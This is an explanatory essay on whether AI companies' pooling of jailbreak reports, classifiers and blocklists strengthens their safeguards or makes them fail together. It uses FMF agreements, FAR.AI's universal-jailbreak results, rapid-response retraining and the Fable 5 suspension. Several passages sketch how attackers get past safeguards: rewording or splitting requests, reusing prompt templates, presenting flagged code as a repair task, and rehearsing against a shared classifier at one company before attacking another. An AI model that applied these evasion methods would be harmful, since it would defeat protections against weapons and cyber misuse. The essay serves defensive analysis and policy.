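# Shared safeguard databases across AI companies: stronger protection or a common point of failure

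## What AI companies share about attacks on their models

AI companies use safeguards to stop their models from helping with harmful requests. Several companies now tell each other about the jailbreaks they find, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. They could go further and run the same detectors or use the same list of things to refuse. This sharing might make every company's safeguards stronger, or it might make them all fail because of the same attack, incorrect list entry or bad update.

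Much depends on what exactly the companies pool, and on where it enters the defences of the company that receives it.

### The layers around a model

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the industry body through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information on threats to their models. Large developers rarely rely on one safeguard, and the FMF's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the layers its members use.

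The innermost layer is the model's own training. Developers show the model examples of refusals, then reward it for responses preferred by human raters or by another AI system based on written principles. This training changes how the model behaves but doesn't remove its capabilities. A model that refuses a direct request may still comply when a user rewords it, splits it into steps or puts it in a different context. Developers can train against each new trick, but if they overdo it, the model starts refusing ordinary medical questions.

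AI companies use classifiers alongside their models to label prompts and responses as allowed or harmful. Input classifiers check the prompt, and output classifiers check the response. Some output classifiers work while the model is still producing the response, so the company can cut it off midway. The simplest way to build a classifier is to instruct an ordinary language model to judge whether a text is harmful. This takes less time than training a dedicated model but uses more computing power on each request. Google's ShieldGemma, Meta's Llama Guard and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are all dedicated models. Anthropic trained its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and is not permitted.

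An even cheaper option is the linear probe, a very small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new version of their model. Companies can share classifiers that work on text, but a probe trained on one company's model would be of little use to the others.

A trained classifier usually produces a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the system blocks a request, so two companies could run the same classifier and refuse quite different requests. Anthropic has described this choice for Claude Fable 5, which it redeployed in mid-2026. Its cybersecurity classifiers sort requests into four groups: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware; high-risk uses, such as penetration testing and developing exploits; low-risk uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems; and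 benign uses, such as debugging. The high-risk and low-risk groups both include honest and dishonest uses. Anthropic blocks the high-risk group for now, saying it cannot yet limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. It also blocks a large fraction of the low-risk group as what it calls a "safety margin". A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more harmless ones, which are called false positives. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

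The outermost layer is account monitoring. A user can break a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent, or spread it over several accounts, and a classifier that judges one exchange at a time is prone to miss this. Companies therefore keep logs and search them afterwards for patterns. Human reviewers check some of what the automated systems flag. They handle ambiguous cases better, but they are slow and may read private conversations. Depending on how serious the matter looks, the company can block the response, end the session or, in severe cases, contact the police. Some companies also verify users' identities and limit sensitive functions to certain users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a similar approach at the company, which uses blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside model training.

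An attacker has to get past every one of these layers that applies to the request. If two companies share one layer but their other layers differ, an attack that beats the shared layer may still fail at either company. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to test safeguards both individually and in combination, because safeguards that work well alone can show new weaknesses when combined. The same caution would apply to a safeguard from outside the company.

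### Four things a company can pass on

In a hypothetical case, testers at company A discover a prompt template, a fixed passage of text with a gap for the question, that gets A's model to answer most of the questions about dangerous pathogens that it normally refuses. The template also works on other subjects, which makes it a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Company A decides to tell company B about it.

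Company A can send company B examples of the attack, including the prompts, the responses they drew, and a note on when they worked. B's staff then try the attack on their own model. If it fails, they add it to their tests. If it works, they write variants of it, or have a model generate them, and use these to retrain the refusals or the classifier. They also have to check that the new version does not turn away real virologists. This might take days or weeks. B then has a safeguard built for its own model, from its own data plus a few examples from A, so there is no particular reason for it to have the same gaps as A's. The drawbacks are the work involved and the risk of a leak, since B now holds a working attack.

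Company A could instead send a signature, a stored pattern that identifies a known attack or harmful item. Here the pattern would match the template's fixed wording. B loads it into a matching tool and can recognise copies within the hour, without understanding why the template works. Such tools are fast and give the same result every time, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, but they miss cases that depend on nuance or context, and a user who rewrites the template will probably avoid detection. For pictures and video, the usual signature is a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone slightly alters the item. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a shared database of these hashes for terrorist content. B still decides how to respond to a match, and might refuse the request or only flag the account for review.

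Sharing a trained classifier ties the two companies more closely. Company A trains one on the template and thousands of variants, then gives B the finished model, which should catch many rewordings that a signature would miss. B can set its own threshold and run its own filters alongside the classifier, but both companies now use the same learned boundary between harmful and harmless, so they share its blind spots. Meta and Google already share classifiers publicly by releasing Llama Guard and ShieldGemma for anyone to download. Attackers can download them too, and practise against them in private for as long as they like.

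The tightest arrangement is a live blocklist, a list of items, accounts or addresses that every member's system automatically refuses. In a similar arrangement, the live verdict, each member's system queries a central service and acts on the reply. When company A adds an attack template to the blocklist, or the account that used it, company B refuses it moments later without reviewing it. A correct entry blocks the attacker at every member company. But if A was careless and the entry also matches wording that vaccine researchers use, those researchers lose access to every member's model at once, until someone corrects the list.

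When A shares raw examples, B's staff make nearly all the decisions between A's discovery of an attack and B's refusal of it. They make fewer further along this range, and none with a live list. The fewer decisions they make, the sooner B can refuse the attack.

### What the members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the FMF in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its early exchanges were modest. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the FMF saw to it that researchers at the other firms heard of the findings. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share such information with one another. The agreement is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories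 of information that it covers:

- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, for example jailbreaks or data poisoning (putting wrong entries into training data on purpose);
- threats, for example the people behind an attack, the route they took, or technical traces they left;
- capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with a biological weapon.

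AI companies share information about attacks to manage risks to national security and public safety, especially from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot swear would presumably fall outside this purpose.

Almost a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* gave the first account of how this had gone. It listed "jailbreak repositories" among the things members had exchanged, which suggests they shared collections of attacks and not just warnings about single ones. Members had also used the exchange to develop evaluation datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that have both harmless and harmful uses. The FMF said it would try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. It also wants to distribute material that would help defenders generally but is too sensitive to publish.

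The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) gives the fullest description of the rules. It includes a table of nine ways a member may use what it receives. In the invented case, B could test its own model with A's template, or generate artificial data from it to train its model to fix a known gap. B could also improve its defences against that method of attack or its systems for spotting misuse, revise its incident plans and internal policies, or study the template as safety research. It could not use the material to improve its product in other ways, because the rules permit use only for safety and security.

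Taken together, the nine uses describe companies that learn from each other's findings and then work on their own systems, which means they pool examples. They probably pool some signatures too, since the permitted uses include developing "indicators of compromise", the security industry's term for traces that defenders use to recognise an intrusion.

The narrow scope is deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will stop contributing if they fear that a regulator or competitor could use the information against them, and that a channel with too loose a mandate fills up with reports nobody can act on. The Forum's executive director raised both concerns again in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, urged policymakers to favor meaningful signals over volume and asked for clear guidance on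 what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

The FMF has not published how many jailbreaks the repositories hold, what form they take or how quickly a new one reaches the other members. It also has not published how often a jailbreak from one member worked on another member's model, which would be the most useful figure for judging the exchange's value. It reports "concrete safety and security improvements" from the first year but does not describe them.

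The Frontier Model Forum has also not disclosed whether its members run any filter in common, such as a joint classifier or a live blocklist. None of its public descriptions of the agreement mentions one, and no title in its *Publications* list as of September 2026 suggests one. This is only weak evidence that no such filter exists, because the channel is confidential by design. The Forum plans to use its infrastructure to "develop, host and distribute a broader range of safety tools and resources". Such a tool could be a set of test questions that each company downloads and uses as it sees fit, or a classifier that every company's system consults.

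### Signs that someone is copying a model

In April 2026 the exchange took on a somewhat different subject, adversarial distillation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect it. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up much of what the other can do. Companies routinely distill their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation becomes adversarial when an outsider does it against the terms of service, for instance to build a rival product.

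Bloomberg Law attributed its report to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Two days later, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, described the arrangement as a plan the companies had announced and said they would publicly report their findings. It is unclear how formal the arrangement is.

Companies have a commercial reason to stop others from copying their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also gives a safety reason, which is that a copy acquires the original's abilities but not necessarily its safeguards. Meserole made the same point to Congress and added that if the copier then releases the model openly, anyone can misuse it with no safeguards to stop them.

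The loosest form of pooling is less suited to distillation than to jailbreaks. If A shares the text of a jailbreak, B can test it on its own model. The individual prompts in a distillation campaign may look ordinary, so the evidence is more likely to lie in who sends them, how many they send and in what pattern. If A reports a suspicious group of accounts, B can search its own logs for the same customers or pattern, but it can't test the report as it would a jailbreak. If the search is inconclusive, B may have to choose between ignoring the report and trusting A. Trusting A leads towards a common blocklist, which might include competitors of one of the AI companies. None of the companies has disclosed which signs they exchange or what a recipient does about them. Meserole said legal guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

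### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

A company that receives a repository of jailbreaks has to decide which to deal with first, and until recently developers had no agreed way to rank them. The disagreement also affects people who report jailbreaks from outside. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, writes from experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release, that developers listen to reports but dispute how severe the problem is and set the timetable for fixing it by themselves. (One remedy on offer is a central clearinghouse for such reports.)

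Anthropic published a draft scale in mid-2026, when Fable 5 returned to the market. The model had been through a brief suspension connected with export controls, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, which also names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners in the drafting. Their pattern was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic wanted developers and governments to be able to talk about a given jailbreak in the same terms. The draft covers cybersecurity only. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

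| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | No gain | Work at the level of an expert, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single software flaw | Many kinds of task |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Much skilled work | The model does most of the work |
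| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the four scores determines the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, which ranges from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, assessors may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it, for example if no quick fix is available or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

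Scores go out of date because the scale measures what a jailbreak adds to the other tools attackers have at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would score as severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same result today would score CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Companies that share a repository would have to rescore its entries periodically to avoid spending effort on ones that no longer matter. A jailbreak also scores zero on the discoverability axis while its finder keeps it confidential, and the maximum if it becomes public. A leak from the repository could therefore raise the severity of many entries at once.

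In November 2026 the FMF proposed its own scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) described it as a CVSS-style rating system that considers what a jailbreak makes possible, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria correspond to three of Anthropic's four axes, and the companies named in the drafting of Anthropic's scale all belong to the FMF, so the FMF's proposal probably grew out of Anthropic's draft. A body other than the FMF might eventually maintain an industry scale. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that OpenAI had confirmed the plan in September.

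Anthropic's draft measures breadth by the tasks a jailbreak works on and has no axis for the number of companies it affects. A jailbreak that works on one developer's model would get the same level as an otherwise similar one that works on every developer's models, unless an assessor used their discretion to raise the second. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a rival method from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, has "blast radius" as its first dimension, meaning how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects. That number may be more useful to a company deciding what to share with competitors, because a jailbreak that works only on its own model gives the others little to fix.

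## The case that pooling strengthens every company's safeguards

An attacker who wants help building a weapon can try every company's model and needs only one of them to comply. Each company mostly sees attacks on its own model. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to research and respond to jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Those records can't show what an attacker tried on ChatGPT or Gemini an hour earlier.

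Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research non-profit MATS, and Gleave point out that attackers already swap methods on forums, social media and chat servers, and that the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking. People who favour pooling want defenders to share what they know too.

### What it costs to break four models

Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has measured how much an attacker's choice of company matters. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are for technical details that have little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed this half. The other half state a harmful aim openly.

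The team then built 1,500 attacks from 67 components, most of which it adapted from public sources. Software combined the components at random for 1,000 attacks, and one experienced tester designed the other 500. To limit costs, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then tried the promising ones on 24, and ran only those that passed both rounds on all 72. It called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

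| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The cost estimates assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. By a second estimate, one attacker would spend $102 to $581 to find and confirm a first jailbreak for the two weaker models, depending on the domain. Biology is the exception, since the random search found no universal jailbreak for it on any of the four models.

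The test probably undercounts successful jailbreaks. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 of the automated grader's judgments by hand and found that it had missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted only about 2% of the failures as successes. The team also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which tend to work better against strong safeguards. By early August someone had found a universal jailbreak that drew help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. However, the graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were accurate, which could make the count too high.

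FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), concludes that an attacker will try other models when one refuses, so the security of the whole field depends heavily on its weakest models. It also reports that every weakness the team found belongs to a known class of attack, and that rival companies already run defences against each class. Timm and colleagues recommend several of these defences, including monitors that read a model's reasoning before the user sees an answer, probes of its internal signals, and separate filters on inputs and outputs.

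This is good evidence that the weaker companies could learn from the stronger ones. It is weaker evidence that they lack a channel for doing so, because FAR.AI also says that developers have described these defences publicly. Google has signed the FMF's sharing agreement, yet its Gemini 3.1 Pro was still broken for $278. SpaceXAI is not an FMF member. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports a similar pattern from tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute could jailbreak every model it tried, but the time needed for some rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Davies credited such gains to engineering investment and found little connection between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks. A sharing channel alone won't protect a company that hasn't made that investment, although shared examples might reduce the investment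 needed.

### How far one example goes

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how much protection a developer can build from a single example of an attack. The study tested six known kinds of jailbreak on three language models, each behind a filter that checked incoming prompts. The defenders saw one successful example of each kind, had another language model write 1,000 variants of it, and retrained the filter on these variants together with harmless prompts.

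The success rate of new attacks of the same kinds fell by a factor of more than 240. If half of such attacks had worked before, about one in 500 would have worked afterwards. The researchers also tested altered versions of each attack that the filter had not trained on, to imitate attackers who adjust their methods. The success rate of these fell by a factor of more than 15. The retrained filter refused harmless prompts only slightly more often than the old one.

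Most of this protection came from work that a recipient can do alone. When the defenders retrained the filter on the single examples without generating variants, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, counting familiar and altered versions together. With 1,000 variants for each kind, about 1.3% did. Another defence used text patterns written by a language model to match the attacks, much like signatures. These patterns also worked well against close copies, but they lost much more of their effect against altered versions than the retrained filter did. A working example is therefore more useful to a recipient than a signature made from it, provided the recipient retrains its filter.

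The models in that study are now several generations old, and its attackers did not know how the defence worked. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who did know might design attacks to evade it. They also noted that responding quickly helps little when a single harmful answer could do great damage, because the defender must first see at least one attack succeed. Pooling reduces this second problem, because a company that learns of a jailbreak from a competitor can block it before anyone has used it on the company's own model.

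Anthropic had to make such a repair to a live product in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. In under three weeks it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The repair had greater side effects than the one in the 2024 experiment. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and the requests it blocks go to an older model. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, had predicted in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that any attempt at a fix would make the model worse for people defending their own software. She also thought that no meaningful fix was possible, but the 99% figure is evidence against that. The technique consisted of requests that honest programmers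 make every day, so a filter could hardly block it without also blocking some harmless requests. Blocking a jailbreak that looks nothing like ordinary use should affect fewer of them.

FAR.AI's tests hint at how companies currently respond to public jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues reworked published methods instead of copying the prompts, because they expected companies to have patched the exact wording of widely circulated prompts. The reworked versions succeeded hundreds of times on two of the four models. The makers of those models may well be blocking individual prompts, but they had not blocked the families those prompts belong to, which Peng's method is meant to do.

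How quickly a company can do this is disputed. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks requires "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. Both could be right about different jailbreaks, but no one has published repair times across companies that would show which kind is more common.

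### Five companies and one jailbreak

A small calculation shows how much time sharing could save. Suppose one jailbreak works on five companies' models, and attackers begin using it on all five on the same day. Each company watches its own traffic and has the same small chance of noticing the jailbreak each day, so noticing it takes 30 days on average. The company then needs five days to retrain its filter.

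If nobody shares, the average company is exposed for 35 days. But the attacker can keep going until the last company closes the gap. When *n* companies search independently, the average wait until the last one notices is 30 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) days. For five companies this is 68.5 days, or 73.5 including the repair.

If the first company to notice tells the others a day later, only the first discovery matters. That discovery takes an average of 30/*n* days, or six days for five companies. Adding one day for the message and five for the repair gives 12 days. Having more companies lengthens the attacker's window if they work alone and shortens it if they share.

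| Arrangement | Average days until no company's model is open to the jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 73.5 |
| All five share | 12 |
| Four share, and the fifth neither tells the others nor hears from them | About 37 |
| All five share, but one takes 60 days to make the repair | About 67 |

Leaving one company out of the arrangement triples the attacker's window, and having one slow member lengthens it even more. Advocates of pooling therefore also have reason to want a minimum standard, as FAR.AI does, and to want SpaceXAI and other non-members included.

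The assumptions favour sharing in three ways. A jailbreak that works on only one company's model gives the others nothing to repair, and how often jailbreaks transfer has to be measured. Companies also don't always discover jailbreaks independently. If someone posts one on social media, all five may see it that afternoon, and a private channel saves little time. Finally, an attacker who loses one jailbreak can look for another, although the search costs money, and if each new jailbreak lasts 12 days instead of 73, the attacker has to pay for a search about six times as often.

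### Reports that stay with one company

Outside researchers find many jailbreaks, but the terms on which they report them tend to keep each finding inside one company. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. For jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement before joining their bounty programmes. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without its consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Sharing matters most when one of these jailbreaks works on both companies' models, but a researcher who discovers this after reporting it to one company has no clear right to tell the other.

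Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Anthropic has since set up a more open channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Submissions are unpaid, but anyone can submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement and report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to have a similarly open channel for every serious kind of harm. They ask companies to let researchers notify governments and other affected developers, to publish their criteria for grading reports, and to keep their channels open all year. They also want the FMF's members to use their existing exchange more and to publish how much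 they use it.

In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse, an independent body that would receive jailbreak reports from outside researchers and grade them all by one standard. It would notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the companies a limited period to fix their models before the researcher could publish the jailbreak. Participating companies would pay for bounties. The clearinghouse would also host datasets for training the companies' classifiers, and publish how long each company took to fix its models. Publishing these times would address the slow company in the table above, which currently faces no public embarrassment for its delays. Sharing datasets goes further than sharing single examples, and could leave classifiers trained on the same data with some of the same gaps.

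Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of software flaws, brought the affected vendors together and published advisories once they have fixes. A group of researchers has begun to connect AI flaw reporting to it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called for shared reporting infrastructure. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released a tool called FLARE-AI, described in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). A person who finds a flaw fills in one form, with six required fields and up to 30 in all. The tool turns the form into a machine-readable report and suggests which developers, coordinators and incident databases should receive it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations without such a tool could take a day or more.

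FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at its release, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. It can also send reports to CERT/CC, whose staff review each one and can arrange disclosure with the affected developers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. FLARE-AI therefore delivers reports as a clearinghouse would, with some human review. But the common grading standard, the bounties and the published repair times don't exist yet, and no developer has to act on the reports it receives.

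### The fear that a report will be used against the company

A company that tells competitors how to jailbreak its model gives them information they could use to harm the company. The suspension of Fable 5 gave companies a concrete reason to fear this, because it began with a finding by Amazon, a fellow FMF member.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top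 AI models* (2026) reported that his letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had given the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers turned the results into test scripts by hand, according to Luta Security. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce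 that too. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would not have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

It is hard to say how much of this counts against pooling. Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, reported that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, and neither company has said whether the report went through the FMF. Amazon also doesn't seem like a rival trying to harm Anthropic, since it had invested $13 billion in the company since 2023, according to GeekWire. A competitor without such a stake would have less reason to avoid doing harm.

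The FMF's safety-and-security rule would offer limited protection, because a company that warns a government about a threat to national security could argue that it is following the rule. The proposed clearinghouse might increase the fear, because it would inform governments at the same time as the companies. Before reporting a jailbreak, a company would want to know how serious it has to be for a government to act. Anthropic complained after the suspension that governments had no agreed standard for when to step in, and it offered its severity scale partly to supply one, but no government has committed to following that scale.

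Companies that receive reports through a pool also worry about liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. If a company received a jailbreak through the pool and didn't fix it, a dated message would show that it knew. That prospect might make a company fix jailbreaks sooner, or it might make it reluctant to join. Legal protection for companies that share and repair in good faith would reduce that reluctance, but if it were too generous it would also remove the pressure to repair.

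Anthropic became more open after the suspension. It set up the new cybersecurity channel, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute to outside pressure, and promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. Other companies may instead have decided to write less down, which would leave no public trace.

### The risk of a leaked repository

A collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to an attacker, and every company that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. Testers already take precautions against this. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, has a disclosure chapter that covers controlling releases and protecting operational details. Timm and colleagues redacted their public report and offer the full version on request to governments, safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers.

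A jailbreak can become public without being stolen. Amazon's report went to the government and to Anthropic, which showed it to Moussouris. Kahn described the technique in *Fortune* four days after Amazon first called officials. The technique was mild, and Moussouris published it to show that, but the same people could have received a more dangerous one.

The harm from a leak would depend on how many entries still work. If members repair their models within days, most stolen entries will no longer work, at least in their exact wording. The remaining danger falls mainly on models that nobody can repair. F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* contrasts the retrained safeguards on Fable 5 with a jailbreak that still works on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't recall the copies that people already have.

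A leak would also help attackers most against the best-defended models. Someone who can break Grok 4.5 for $58 gains little from a stolen list, but a working universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would save an attacker at least $14,000, by FAR.AI's estimate. The companies with the strongest safeguards therefore risk the most by contributing, and other companies could probably learn the most from them.

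Some of this risk is avoidable. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, one example of each kind of attack was enough, and the defenders generated the other thousand themselves. A repository could hold a single example of each kind, release it only to companies whose models it affects, and delete it once they have fixed the problem. Jailbreaks would also circulate without a repository. Anthropic has written that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid channel may be tempted to sell what they find on a black market, and many already post their jailbreaks on X, where attackers can read them the same day companies do.

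## The case that pooling makes safeguards fail together

Companies that run the same classifier share its blind spots, so an attack that beats it at one company can beat it at all of them. The best-known argument against this kind of sharing comes from computer security, where people have debated for over twenty years whether it is dangerous for everyone to run the same software.

### The monoculture argument

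Microsoft Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and five other security specialists (2003) argued that this was dangerous, just as a farmer who grows a single crop can be ruined by one blight. They called it a monoculture, a population of systems so alike that one weakness affects them all. Geer later wrote, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word in computing, in 1997.

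Their evidence included two worms, Nimda and Slammer. Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, and these two spread very fast because the next computer was very likely to be running the same software. Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw Slammer exploited six months earlier, but many users had not installed it.

Geer and colleagues distinguished between spare capacity and variety. A spare computer protects well against random faults, because two machines seldom break down at the same moment, but not against a worm that exploits a flaw in both. An organisation needs different kinds of machines to defend against such a worm, and the seven proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry. The distinction is valid, although the trade association that published their report had an interest in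 this conclusion because it had warned about software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft.

A classifier that every AI company ran would be a monoculture in this sense. Unlike a worm, though, a jailbreak can't copy itself from one company to the next. People have to spread it, although attackers who swap methods on forums may do this quickly. Also, every computer that Slammer infected added to the damage, whereas an attacker who already has instructions for a weapon from one model gains little by getting them from four more.

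Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply a similar argument to AI models themselves in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A small number of models now underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can affect all three sectors at once. They add that models from different developers may share weaknesses, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. Elsewhere they say some harms may call for layered safeguards. Layers only compensate for each other's limits if they fail on different attacks, and a common filter would make one more layer the same across companies.

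These warnings concern what happens when something goes wrong, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even in normal conditions. In the paper's model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or with a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next name on the same list, with the same errors, whereas if both use their own evaluators, the second firm judges the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on ranking errors, there is always some algorithm that each firm would do better to adopt whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people overall if neither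 adopted it.

The size of this effect is uncertain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) put an upper limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and found no grave risk to overall welfare there. The mechanism also depends on firms competing for the same people. When one company blocks a prompt, another can still judge it, so the theorem does not carry over to filters. The incentive problem might carry over, because a company choosing between its own filter and a better shared one will compare how many attacks each would miss on its own service. It has little reason to count what everyone else loses when all the filters become alike.

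### Practising on one company to attack another

An attacker trying to get past company B's filter normally has to practise on B's service, and each failed attempt leaves a record that B's account monitoring might pick up. If A and B run the same classifier, the attacker can practise at A and send B only the finished prompt, so B sees only the successful attempt. How much attackers can practise against any member would then in effect depend on the member with the weakest monitoring. If a copy of the classifier leaked, attackers could practise in private, as they already can with Llama Guard and ShieldGemma.

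*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that an evasion that works against one instance of an AI system defending software also works against related instances. This is almost certain for exact copies, since the same classifier gives the same prompt the same score. Members can set different thresholds, but an attacker who can see when A blocks a prompt can keep adjusting it until it passes by a wide margin. The attacker must also get past B's other layers, which can't be tested at A. Members could further limit this tactic by telling each other which accounts are probing the filter.

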